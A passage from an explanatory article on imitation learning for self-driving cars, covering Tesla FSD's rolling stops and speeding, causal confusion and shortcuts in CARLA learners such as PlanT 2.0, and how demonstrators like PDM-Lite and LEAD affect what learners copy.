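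In 2023, a recall of 362,758 Tesla vehicles again listed incomplete stops, along with driving straight on from turn-only lanes, according to Fortune (2023). The recall came before version 12 of the driving software, which Tesla presented as learned end to end. Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of hand-written code and version 12 had almost none.

Musk demonstrated FSD version 12 in a live video in August 2023. He said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, and that it had learned from videos of people driving. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators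 insisted.

Tesla's rolling stops are the best-known candidate for a human habit passed on to a commercial car, and copying is a likely explanation. If 99.5% of the demonstrations at stop signs show a rolling stop, a learner that takes its most probable action will roll every time. Full stops would outweigh rolling ones only if each recording of a full stop counted more than 199 times as much as each recording of a rolling one. Tesla therefore has a strong reason to treat stop signs as a special case.

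The demonstration shows only one car at one stop sign. Kothari gives no count of stops and no comparison with a version trained on drivers who always stop. The 0.5% figure has no accompanying definition of stopping. Earlier FSD software also failed to stop fully, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that the network learned it from people. Teslarati, citing Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, reported that US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that bend traffic rules, such as creeping past stop signs.

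### Recent evidence from Tesla

Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated submission for European approval with data up to November 2025, says that the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators have driven almost two million miles in Europe to supply such examples. Tesla could have tested the effect of this deliberate change of demonstrator, but none of the submission's eight studies compares a network trained on the operators' driving with one trained on ordinary owners' driving.

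Speeding may be a habit carried over from human drivers, who also tend to speed along with the traffic. In its submission, Tesla asks for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. It examined 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when the system was above the limit, and found that the car drove no faster than the median vehicle around it in 98% of the high-speed cases. But Tesla describes the system as adjusting its maximum speed, which could be a separate setting rather than something the network learned. The sample also contains only moments above the limit, so it can't be used to estimate how often the car speeds.

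Other human habits seem to have weakened. FSD had 83–95% fewer harsh accelerations and 55–75% fewer episodes of strong sideways acceleration than people driving Teslas with active safety features. This may be because a learner that takes the most probable action drops what its demonstrators do only rarely. Tesla may also have chosen its demonstrators carefully, or drivers may switch FSD on mainly in easy conditions. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic density, weather or time of day in its fleet data.

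Some reported faults don't look like human habits. In an investigation opened in 2025, NHTSA described cars with FSD engaged that entered junctions against a red light and crashed, at least some of them after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The training data presumably contains few drivers who stop for a red light and then set off into traffic, and the repeated failures at one place suggest that something about that junction caused them.

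NHTSA's request for information in the same investigation, which covers all versions of FSD, also mentions cars going straight from turn-only lanes. The software could have learned this by copying bad drivers, but the 2023 recall listed the same fault in the older software, so a misread lane marking or a poor map would explain it just as easily.

### A test for inherited lane preference

Abbeel and Ng changed only the demonstrator's lane preference, but their learner was not a camera-based network. The Volvo, Wayve and RedLight-VLA experiments used modern networks but did not change the demonstrator, and Tesla's submission contains no such test. These sources do not show how much of a lane preference a modern network would copy. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed how to test this for braking by training learners on two versions of PDM-Lite. A similar test for lane choice could vary the constants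 in MOBIL, the lane-change rule. PDM-Lite would not be suitable because it takes its lane from the route.

1. Prepare three versions of a scripted demonstrator that differ only in lane bias: 0.3 m/s² towards the right, none, and 0.3 m/s² towards the left. Set the threshold to 0.1 m/s² and the politeness factor to zero.
2. Record each version on the same roads with two lanes in each direction and the same initial traffic. Start half the drives in each lane and leave out exits, so that nobody has a reason to get into position early.
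3. Train the same network on an equal number of frames from each version. Repeat this several times with different random starting weights, to see how much the result varies by chance.
4. Let each learner drive on new roads, starting in the right lane. Arrange the traffic so that moving left would gain anything from −0.4 to 0.6 m/s².
5. For each learner, find the gain at which it moves left in half of the drives.

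The learner needs cameras that show the vehicles behind it, since the demonstrator takes them into account. It also needs many separate drives, because with 100 drives at one gain, the standard error of the share of drives in which the car moves left can be as large as 5 percentage points. Counting every frame as a new observation would make this error look far smaller than it is.

The right-biased demonstrator moves left when the gain exceeds 0.4 m/s², the unbiased one when it exceeds 0.1, and the left-biased one when it exceeds −0.2. The thresholds of the two biased demonstrators therefore differ by 0.6. If the learners trained on them switched at 0.35 and 0.05, a difference of 0.3, they would have copied half of the preference. A difference above 0.6 would mean that they had exaggerated it.

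The two switching points average 0.1 m/s² for the demonstrators and 0.2 m/s² for these learners. The learners therefore lean to the right by an extra 0.1 m/s² whichever way their demonstrator leaned, and this extra lean must come from the roads, the traffic or the network. Comparing a right-biased demonstrator with an unbiased one would not separate it as neatly from the inherited bias.

One difficulty remains. A demonstrator that prefers the right lane also records more views from the right lane, so its decisions and its mix of situations change together. The remedy is to let one program drive and another supply the labels, as DAgger does with a learner at the wheel. This gives four training sets:

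| Program that drives | Program that labels | Learner's preference if it follows the labels | Learner's preference if it follows the situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-biased | Right-biased | Right | Right |
| Right-biased | Left-biased | Left | Right |
| Left-biased | Right-biased | Right | Left |
| Left-biased | Left-biased | Left | Left |

The two middle rows decide the matter. A result in between would show how much each source contributes.

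A version with human drivers would be harder. One could ask the same people to keep right on some days and left on others, on a road where both are legal, much as Abbeel and Ng did with one driver. Using people's natural habits instead would take far more data. Wayve's eight training drivers supplied about 27 hours, or 3.4 hours each on average. A one-camera model trained on a quarter of the full dataset needed a safety driver to take over every 44 m, compared with every 222 m when trained on all of it, so a separate network for each driver would have had far too little data to drive well. Training one network on all the drivers, with the driver's identity as an extra input, and then changing only the identity during the test would be more practical. The drivers would all have to cover the same routes, because otherwise the network could use the identity to infer the road rather than the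 driver's habits.

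## How a harmless habit becomes a harmful shortcut

A habit that never hurts the demonstrator can still cause the learner to crash. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, as a careful driver should. In its recordings, that lane is always clear once the car has begun to turn out, so a learner can predict PDM-Lite's speed very well by checking whether its own car has begun to turn, without looking at the traffic. When the learner drives, it may begin to turn at the wrong moment and continue into an oncoming car.

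The car's angle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the demonstrator's action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Behaviour cloning cannot distinguish shortcuts from reasons if both predict the recorded actions equally well.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks that learn from the same drives. One receives a view of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies, as this one does, on something that merely accompanies the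 demonstrator's action.

Training does not catch the mistake because the rule is right on almost every recorded frame. Suppose a recording has 200 frames, the driver brakes during 20 consecutive frames, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. But when a network drives by this rule, the light starts off, so the network never brakes. If something else made it brake once, it would keep braking indefinitely.

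De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five simple tasks, including three Atari games, by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the learner observes. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match learners without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

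They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version the copycat problem, in which a learner that can infer its previous action from its recent history tends to repeat that action.

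Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed such failures to covariate shift instead. The two explanations are compatible, because a shortcut does no damage while the demonstrator drives and the cue still occurs together with the real reason for an action. When the learner drives, they stop occurring together, which is a covariate shift. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since more recordings of the same driving leave the cue and the reason just as closely linked.

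### The stationary car

In an early case in CARLA, cars stopped and did not start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, recorded a scripted demonstrator with privileged information. It drove at a steady 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed to about 15 km/h in turns. It usually stopped for a good reason, such as a red light, and stayed still for many frames. The learner received its own speed as an input and came to associate zero speed with no throttle, so once it had stopped, its zero speed led it to stay stopped.

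Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a drive as a case of it if the car used no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. They trained learners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of drives that failed this way rose with more data. In most conditions, the learner trained on 10 hours did best. The extra hours added more waiting but little variety.

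To remedy this, they made the network also estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged it to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and because these figures cover every kind of failure, they do not show how much of the gain came from cars that started again.

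### Editing the scene

Shortcuts are hard to find in a camera-based learner because changing one thing in an image usually changes others. *PlanT 2.0*, a November 2025 paper by Simon Gerstenecker, Andreas Geiger and Katrin Renz of the University of Tübingen, avoids this problem by using a learner without a camera. The learner, also called PlanT 2.0, receives a list of nearby objects with their true positions, sizes, orientations and speeds. It also receives its route, the speed limit and a coarse map of the road. It uses these inputs to plan a path and a series of positions over the next two seconds.

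Moving a car in this list means changing a few numbers. The researchers shifted, rotated or removed one object in a scene and compared the new plan with the old one. Sometimes they moved the learner's own car. Since everything else stayed the same, any change in the plan had to come from the edit. The learner could not have failed to detect the object, because its input included the object's exact position.

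PlanT 2.0 learned by behaviour cloning from about 500,000 recorded moments of PDM-Lite's driving. The table shows how the two compare.

| Test | Measure | PlanT 2.0 | PDM-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | Driving score | 74.7 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 92.4 | 97.02 |
| Bench2Drive | Scenarios solved | 83.8% | 92.27% |
| Official validation routes | Normalised driving score | 28.6 | 61.55 |
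| Official validation routes | Share of route completed | 90.6% | 92.35% |

The normalised score adjusts the infraction penalty for distance, because the validation routes average 12.4 km and most drives incur several penalties. It cannot be compared with PDM-Lite's ordinary driving score of 36 on these routes.

On Longest6 v2 the learner did about as well as its demonstrator, with a difference of 1.7 points that is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.1 between training runs. But those routes lack the newer traffic scenarios. On the validation routes, which have them, the learner covered nearly as much distance as PDM-Lite but got less than half the score, so it must have committed far more infractions. The learner's score of 28.6 there still overstates its ability, because the training data included the town where the validation routes are. Without that town the score fell to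 13.4, though this also removed almost 40% of the original data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the rest. Many of the failures on Bench2Drive occurred where the car had to steer around something.

### The car's own angle as a green light

To test how the learner decides to overtake, the researchers placed it behind an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, then rotated its car and recorded the speed it planned. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at a rotation of about 10–15°, even though the oncoming traffic was still there.

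*PlanT 2.0* traces this to two features of the data. PDM-Lite begins to turn only when the road is free, and the dataset contains only drives that ended well. Two rules therefore fit the recordings equally well:

| Situation | In the recordings? | Rule 1: always check the traffic | Rule 2: check the traffic until the car has turned, then go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car straight, oncoming traffic | Yes | Wait | Wait |
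| Car straight, road clear | Yes | Go | Go |
| Car turned, road clear | Yes | Go | Go |
| Car turned, oncoming traffic | No, or hardly ever | Wait | Go |

The learner behaves roughly as if it had learned the second rule. Once it starts to overtake, it continues without checking again whether it should. A small steering error while it waits, or a car that appears late, can put it in the situation in the bottom row, which it has not practiced.

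### Memorised lane changes and small clearances

PDM-Lite always swerves the same way, and the learner had memorised that swerve. When the researchers moved the learner's car closer to a construction site, the learner still planned a lane change about as steep as usual, and the path ran into the obstacle. For example, if a memorised lane change takes 20 m to move the car 3.5 m sideways, a car that starts it 10 m before the obstacle will have moved only about half of the 3.5 m when it gets there.

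PDM-Lite can safely pass close to obstacles because it knows exactly where they are and follows its own path accurately. The learner sometimes scraped along the side of an obstacle, most often because it returned to its lane too early. PDM-Lite used the same steering controller without this problem, so the researchers conclude that the learner's predicted path was the cause.

The risk of a small clearance depends on the learner's accuracy. If the learner's sideways error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 cm, it would touch the obstacle on about 9% of passes with a clearance of 20 cm, and on fewer than 0.1% with 50 cm. A demonstrator with almost no error would be safe at either distance, so a programmer looking only at its record would have no reason to choose the larger one.

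### Braking too early, and driving on after a crash

In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the learner. The learner has to predict its own position over the next two seconds, so the training labels from just before the parked car moves already include PDM-Lite's braking. The arrangement of parked cars is also unique to this scenario, so the learner can recognise it and brake before the car pulls out.

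Braking in advance, though seemingly prudent, leads to a collision here. In CARLA, when the parked car pulls out depends partly on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays the pull-out. The learner then gets closer to the still-parked car than it ever did in training. At distances below about 6 m, the learner planned to drive at 36 km/h, as if the parked car were not there.

The learner also keeps driving after a collision, often into something else. A human driver would stop, but the learner's recordings contain no crashes, so it has no example of what to do after one. CARLA's scoring does little to encourage stopping either, because a car that keeps going may finish the route and score more, while one that stays put may have its run ended for blocking the road.

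### Demonstrator, scenario or input

Only some of these faults come from PDM-Lite. Others come from the uniformity of CARLA's scenarios, or from what the learner receives as input or has to predict.

| What the learner does | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Treats its own rotation as a sign that the road is clear | PDM-Lite never starts to overtake and then stops, and failed drives are missing |
| Cannot make a steeper lane change | PDM-Lite's fixed paths, together with the few scenarios that need a lane change |
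| Grazes obstacles | PDM-Lite's small clearances |
| Brakes before a parked car moves | The two-second prediction and a recognisable scenario |
| Swerves for construction cones that are not in its way | Construction sites that all look alike |
| Plans to stop closer to a pedestrian when the speed limit is higher | The learner receives the speed limit but not its own speed |
| Hits fences while making room for oncoming traffic | The learner receives no fences |
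| Drives on after a crash | Recordings without crashes |

The cones are the best evidence that uniform scenarios lead to shortcuts. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane or beside the road, the learner still swerved as if the site blocked its way. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign in its path, the learner did not react. PDM-Lite always responded correctly to a construction site in its lane, but the learner could not have found out that the cones' position mattered unless PDM-Lite had also encountered cones in other places.

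Speed limits cause a different problem. The learner has no information about its own speed, so it seems to infer it from the limit, an error that PDM-Lite does not make and so could not have passed on. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing, raising the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. A faster car needs more distance to brake, but the car's actual speed had not changed.

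These explanations are based on tests of one trained model and an inspection of its data. The edits show which cues the learner uses, but not that it would have used others if trained to copy a different demonstrator, since the paper reports no such retraining.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides some further evidence from closed-loop tests on 100 pairs of CARLA routes that differ only in one unfamiliar element. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean of driving score and success rate fell from 86.4 on the familiar routes to 64.8 on the altered ones. Removing the cones at construction sites lowered its score from 100 to 0, and it swerved widely around a single harmless mailbox on the centre line.

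Two camera-based learners that also copied PDM-Lite used different cues. TransFuser++, which also has a laser scanner, fell from 33 to 0 at construction sites without the main warning sign, which PlanT 2.0 ignored. SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. The demonstrations and scenarios thus allowed several shortcuts, and a learner's inputs and design also affected which one it took.

When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, HiP-AD scored 11.4 and PlanT 2.0 scored 11.7. Nguyen and colleagues note that HiP-AD was trained on a different dataset, so PDM-Lite's habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation for that failure. They are also unlikely to fully explain why PlanT 2.0's score dropped by 69.5% when trucks or hay bales blocked the road completely, because CARLA's usual scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get around, and no demonstrator would have had a reason to stop and wait.

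An extended version of PDM-Lite scored only slightly lower on the altered routes, dropping from 96.3 to 94.6. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had added rules for the new scenarios, so the result mainly confirms that the routes are passable.

### Varied demonstrations

*PlanT 2.0* recommends more variation in PDM-Lite's driving but does not test it. The variation would have to break the link between the cue the learner uses and the demonstrator's reason for acting. Suppose the car has turned by 10° or more in 1,000 recorded moments, and the road is clear in all of them. If we added 250 moments in which the car has turned but the demonstrator brakes for approaching traffic, rotation would be a wrong guide in a fifth of cases, and the learner would benefit from checking the traffic. Adding a random wobble to PDM-Lite's path would help much less, since the road would still be clear every time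 it pulled out. For lane changes, the demonstrator would have to start from many different distances and adjust how sharply it steers to match.

Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, tried a related idea with real traffic. While a recorded car waits at a red light, other cars nearby may be turning or changing lanes. The researchers treated some of those cars as additional demonstrators and redrew the scene from each one's position. They favoured cars whose heading changed a lot, using the probability

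$$P(i)=\frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}},$$

where $h_i$ is the total change in car $i$'s heading and $\tau$ sets how strongly the choice favours turning cars. If one car turns by 1.5 radians and another by 0.5, the first is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at $\tau=0.5$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\tau=0.1$.

They report fewer collisions and, using only a tenth of the dataset, results comparable to training on all of it. In their smallest experiment, with 1,000 scenarios, the effect was less clear. The milder setting raised the overall score from 58.6 to 60.3 and left the collision score almost unchanged. The stronger setting improved the collision score from 83.0 to 85.9 but lowered the overall score to 57.2. The method adds new drivers and new situations at the same time, and the experiments do not test whether a particular shortcut disappears.

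### Wider margins

*PlanT 2.0* also only suggests larger clearances, and notes that they would make passing obstacles less efficient. The car would swing out further and might have to wait for a longer gap in traffic.

The closest test comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who made PDM-Lite more cautious. Among other changes, their version brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, and it treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path. The same learner scored 34.1 on Longest6 v2 after copying this version and 22.5 after copying the original, while the demonstrator's own score stayed at 73. However, the new version also reacted to fewer things the learner could not see, and the experiment did not vary the clearance for passing obstacles, so it does not show the effect of wider margins alone.

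### Position augmentation

PlanT 2.0 was trained with position augmentation, which slightly shifts and rotates the car in the training data. The researchers say this weakened the rotation shortcut but do not report by how much, and the jump at 10–15° remained. They suggest stronger augmentation.

Waymo had tried something stronger years earlier in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which trained a network on about 60 days of human driving. To create extra examples, the researchers moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, rotated it by up to 60°, and drew a smooth path back. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

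In 20 simulated approaches to a curve from a bad starting position, the network never recovered without augmentation. With augmentation, it recovered in the half with lower starting speeds. But with or without augmentation, it hit a parked car in about half of another 20 tests. The collision rate fell to 10% only when Bansal and colleagues also penalised predicted collisions and driving off the road, and switched off the copying objective for a random half of the examples. Augmentation mainly taught the network how to return to its path, rather than when to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre.

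### Removing misleading inputs

The most direct remedy is to withhold the cue, and researchers have tried this several times. Bansal and colleagues worried that a network with access to its past motion would stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down, and would therefore never stop. They hid the past motion in half of the training examples. The network responded correctly when they added or removed stop signs in 20 simulated scenes, but every version they tested was trained this way, so the effect of hiding past motion is unknown. Sonmez and colleagues gave their learner no history of its own motion.

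Removing a cue can hurt the learner if the cue is also useful. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed because, in preliminary experiments, including it did more harm than good. The learner therefore relies on the speed limit instead, and near the parked car it cannot tell whether it has already stopped. The researchers also hid stationary pedestrians. CARLA's pedestrians wait for the car to come close before they cross, so a learner that waited for them could wait forever. Hiding them avoids this deadlock but leaves the learner unable to slow down for someone standing at the kerb.

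De Haan and colleagues developed a way to find which inputs to remove. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then tested subsets by letting the network act or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the subsets led to different actions. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every subset. A few dozen trial runs were enough in the two simplest tasks. In the Atari games, choosing subsets by reward worked, but asking the demonstrator did not.

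The method would not obviously help with the rotation shortcut, because it either keeps an input for every purpose or removes it entirely. A car needs its angle to steer and goes wrong only when it also uses the angle to decide whether to go.

DAgger could address that case more directly, since the learner would reach the missing situation by itself and PDM-Lite would label it. *PlanT 2.0* does not test this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes querying the demonstrator in this way as the general but resource-intensive remedy, and notes that none of the specialised fixes has been shown to work on another form of causal confusion. DAgger also requires a demonstrator that can label the situation well. PDM-Lite may not be able to, because it is rarely or never halfway into the oncoming lane with a car approaching.

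## Why a good driver can be a bad teacher

PDM-Lite solves 92% of the scenarios on Bench2Drive, while TransFuser++ and SimLingo, two camera-based learners that copied it, solve about 67%. Copying errors and shortcuts explain some of the difference. But PDM-Lite also uses information that the learners' sensors don't capture, and more training can't teach them to copy decisions that depend on it. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

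### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a van is parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian behind it is about to walk into the road in 10% of otherwise identical scenes. The demonstrator reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator. It stops if someone is there and otherwise drives past at 10 m/s, and both decisions are right. The learner's camera shows only the van, so the same image is labelled 10 m/s in 90% of cases and 0 m/s in the other 10%.

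A learner that minimises squared error drives at 9 m/s, the speed $v$ that minimises $0.9\,(v-10)^2+0.1\,v^2$. One that minimises absolute error drives at 10 m/s. A learner trained with log loss that samples its actions stops for one van in ten at random, whether or not anyone is behind it.

None of this helps the pedestrian. Say that the pedestrian comes into view 8 m ahead, and that the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s²:

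| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 11.3 m | 6.2 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 7.6 m | 0 (stops in time) |

A driver who can't see behind the van should approach at about 7 m/s, which adds 1.3 seconds over 30 m. The demonstrator never does this, because it always has the information to determine whether it must stop. The recordings therefore contain no slow approaches, and collecting more of them wouldn't add any.

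Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, prove the general form of this result. If $b$ is what the learner has observed and $s$ is the true situation, the policy that best imitates the demonstrator $\pi$ is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid b)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid b}\big[\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner. For the van, this average is a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping.

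One example is a walker who has to reach the other side of a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The walker loses 2 points for each step and 100 for stepping on the weak ice, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. A program that knew where the patch was went straight across and scored 10.66. A learner trained on its demonstrations couldn't see the patch, did the same, and averaged −26.6. Walking round the lake would have scored 4, but the demonstrator scored more by crossing, so it never showed that route.

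Privileged information, which the demonstrator has and the learner lacks, is not harmful in itself. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for perfect copying: given what the learner observes, nothing else the demonstrator observes changes its action. For example, a scripted driver can read the position of a visible car from the simulator, as long as the learner's camera image is enough to determine the same action.

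DAgger doesn't obviously help. When the learner approaches the van at 9 m/s, the demonstrator still labels the situation "10" or "stop" depending on whether a pedestrian is behind it, so the average is the same as before. Once the pedestrian is visible, the label is always "stop", but at 9 m/s that comes about 3 m too late.

### Braking for what the camera shows

The retuned version of PDM-Lite, which brakes later and more sharply for pedestrians, was an early attempt to deal with this in CARLA. Learners trained on it had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions as those trained on the original, though the demonstrator's own collision rate did not change. Zimmerlin and colleagues, who reported this in December 2024, think the new recordings helped because they link braking to an obvious cue, a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Learners trained on the original version had to work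 out from the scene where a pedestrian might appear.

That explanation fits the van example well, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The retuning changed at least eight constants, and braking later also means braking more sharply, which may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to visibility. The fourfold drop is a single approximate figure.

Some of the remaining failures show that retuning didn't remove the gap. One learner turned a corner at night and hit a pedestrian who was barely visible until the headlights reached them a few frames before the collision. The demonstrator would have braked earlier, while the camera image was still dark. By the time the learner could see the pedestrian, it was closer to them and moving faster than the demonstrator had ever been in that situation, so it had no recordings of what to do.

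Another scenario requires the car to make way for an emergency vehicle coming from behind. The learner had no rear camera, and its laser scanner couldn't tell an ambulance from any other vehicle, so more training with the same sensors would not have solved this.

A third failure looks similar, but its cause is less certain. At roadworks, the learner waited for a gap in the oncoming traffic and moved into the opposite lane. While the traffic cones were in the camera image, it planned a path back to its own lane. When they left the image, it planned to stay in the opposite lane, and it often hit an oncoming car. PDM-Lite doesn't have this fault because the shifted section of its route ends at a fixed place, so it returns to its lane whatever it can see. But the laser scanner still detected the cones after they left the camera image. The learner therefore had at least some of the information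 it needed and didn't use it, so the failure is partly due to a shortcut.

### LEAD

Nguyen and colleagues took the idea much further by rewriting PDM-Lite to act, as far as possible, on what the learner could observe. They called the new demonstrator LEAD and presented the work in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

Some of their changes limit what the demonstrator may react to. It ignores pedestrians and vehicles outside the learner's camera view, taking into account their size, the weather and the time of day. It stops only for traffic lights within that view. The learner isn't given the speed limit and only occasionally sees speed limit signs, so the demonstrator drives no faster than the vehicles around it, even where the posted limit is higher.

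PDM-Lite knows the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it can pass through gaps that would be reckless for a driver who has to estimate them. LEAD is therefore more cautious than PDM-Lite around nearby hazards and oncoming cars, and it also slows down at night and in heavy rain.

To test the new demonstrator, the researchers recorded as much driving as in the original dataset, in the same places, and trained the same network, TransFuser++, on each. They trained three models per dataset:

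| Training data | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| LEAD | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |

The gains are large compared with the spread between models, so they are probably real. The gain is much larger on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive, and route length explains only part of the difference. A Longest6 v2 route is about 13 times as long as a Bench2Drive route, and penalties multiply. If the small gain on Bench2Drive compounded over the longer distance, the Longest6 v2 score would rise by about a quarter, but it rose by half. The two benchmarks contain different traffic, which may account for the rest.

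This is the best evidence so far that a demonstrator can teach better without driving better, but the two demonstrators aren't quite equal. Both score 73 on Longest6 v2 and about 97 on Bench2Drive, but LEAD completes 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction and PDM-Lite completes 92.3%. On Longest6 v2, LEAD covers 93% of the distance and PDM-Lite covers 100%, so LEAD must commit fewer or milder infractions to reach the same score. Some of the learner's improvement may therefore come from copying a safer driver. The changes were also made together, so the experiment can't show whether visibility or precision mattered more.

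Hiding information from a hand-written program also doesn't make it cautious. If the demonstrator can no longer see the pedestrian behind the van, it always drives past at 10 m/s until someone appears. Its labels are now consistent, so the learner can copy them, but the recordings still contain no examples of slowing down for a van that might hide a person. A programmer has to write a rule for that, just as slowing down at night needs its own rule.

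### Over-reliance on the next route point

PDM-Lite and LEAD follow a dense line of route points, while the learner gets only the simulator's next "target point", which may be far away. This is also an imitation gap, because the dense route includes lane changes that the learner can't yet infer from its single point.

In the recordings, the demonstrator's path always leads to the target point, so a network can do well by steering towards it. This habit brings the car back when it has drifted off its route, even though the recordings contain no examples of recovery. But it causes problems when the point is awkwardly placed.

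After switching to the new demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues still saw two common failures. If the target point was far away or oddly placed, such as behind the car in a roundabout, path planning failed. If the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered hard towards it regardless of what was in the way. Both failures happened in clear weather and light traffic, which suggested that neither poor visibility nor the demonstrator caused them.

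They traced the problem partly to the design of the network. TransFuser++ first analysed the scene with a large transformer, then passed the planned path through a much smaller recurrent network. Only the smaller network received the target point, so the point strongly influenced the path at the last stage, when the model had little chance to weigh it against the traffic. The planned speed didn't depend on the target point, so a car that was off its route could turn sharply towards the point at a speed chosen for driving straight on.

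The researchers removed the small network and fed in the target point earlier, together with the scene information. Then they gave the learner the previous, current and next target points, and switched to a new point sooner. The table shows these changes added to the previous one. The second-to-last row combines the best sensors with a larger image network and 73 hours of driving instead of 40.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
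|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with PDM-Lite data | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| New demonstrations | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors, larger network | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD, the demonstrator | 73 | 96.8 |

The first three changes gained 19.6 points on Longest6 v2, and the demonstrations account for 59% of that gain. On Bench2Drive, the demonstrations account for only 24% of a 5.7-point gain, and route information accounts for the rest. The last 1.4 points on Longest6 v2, from the extra target points, are smaller than the spread between models and could be due to chance.

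Zimmerlin and colleagues had already tried giving TransFuser++ two target points, and its score on their short routes fell from 85 to 82. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that extra points help only if the network can relate them to the scene. However, their fix made the car leave its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the next point. That shortcut had compensated for a missing skill and hidden the effects of covariate shift.

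### The distance that remains

Giving the learner better sensors can also narrow the gap. With the smaller image network and cameras on all sides, the learner scored 43 on Longest6 v2. Adding radar, which measures speed directly, raised this to 52. A laser scanner also raised it to 52, with more variation between models.

The best version of the learner is within 2 points of its demonstrator on Bench2Drive, but this understates the gap because an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly. On the stricter measure of routes without any infraction, it reaches 86.8%, 10 points behind the demonstrator. On Longest6 v2, it is 11 points behind.

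On 12 km validation routes in a town absent from the training data, the new learner had a normalised driving score of 4.0, compared with 2.1 for TransFuser++ and 58.5 for PDM-Lite. It drove more safely than TransFuser++ but covered less of the route, 40% instead of 50%. Including the town in the training data raised its score only to 14.7. Making the demonstrator easier to copy therefore closed very little of the gap to PDM-Lite in this test. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning itself, in particular to errors that build up and the car's inability to return to the route.

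They also tested on recordings from real roads, where adding CARLA data improved scores slightly. This doesn't show whether LEAD is a good demonstrator, because they used only labels from that data, such as vehicle positions. They left out LEAD's driving because its style differs from that of the people who drove the real cars.

### Do better demonstrators make better learners?

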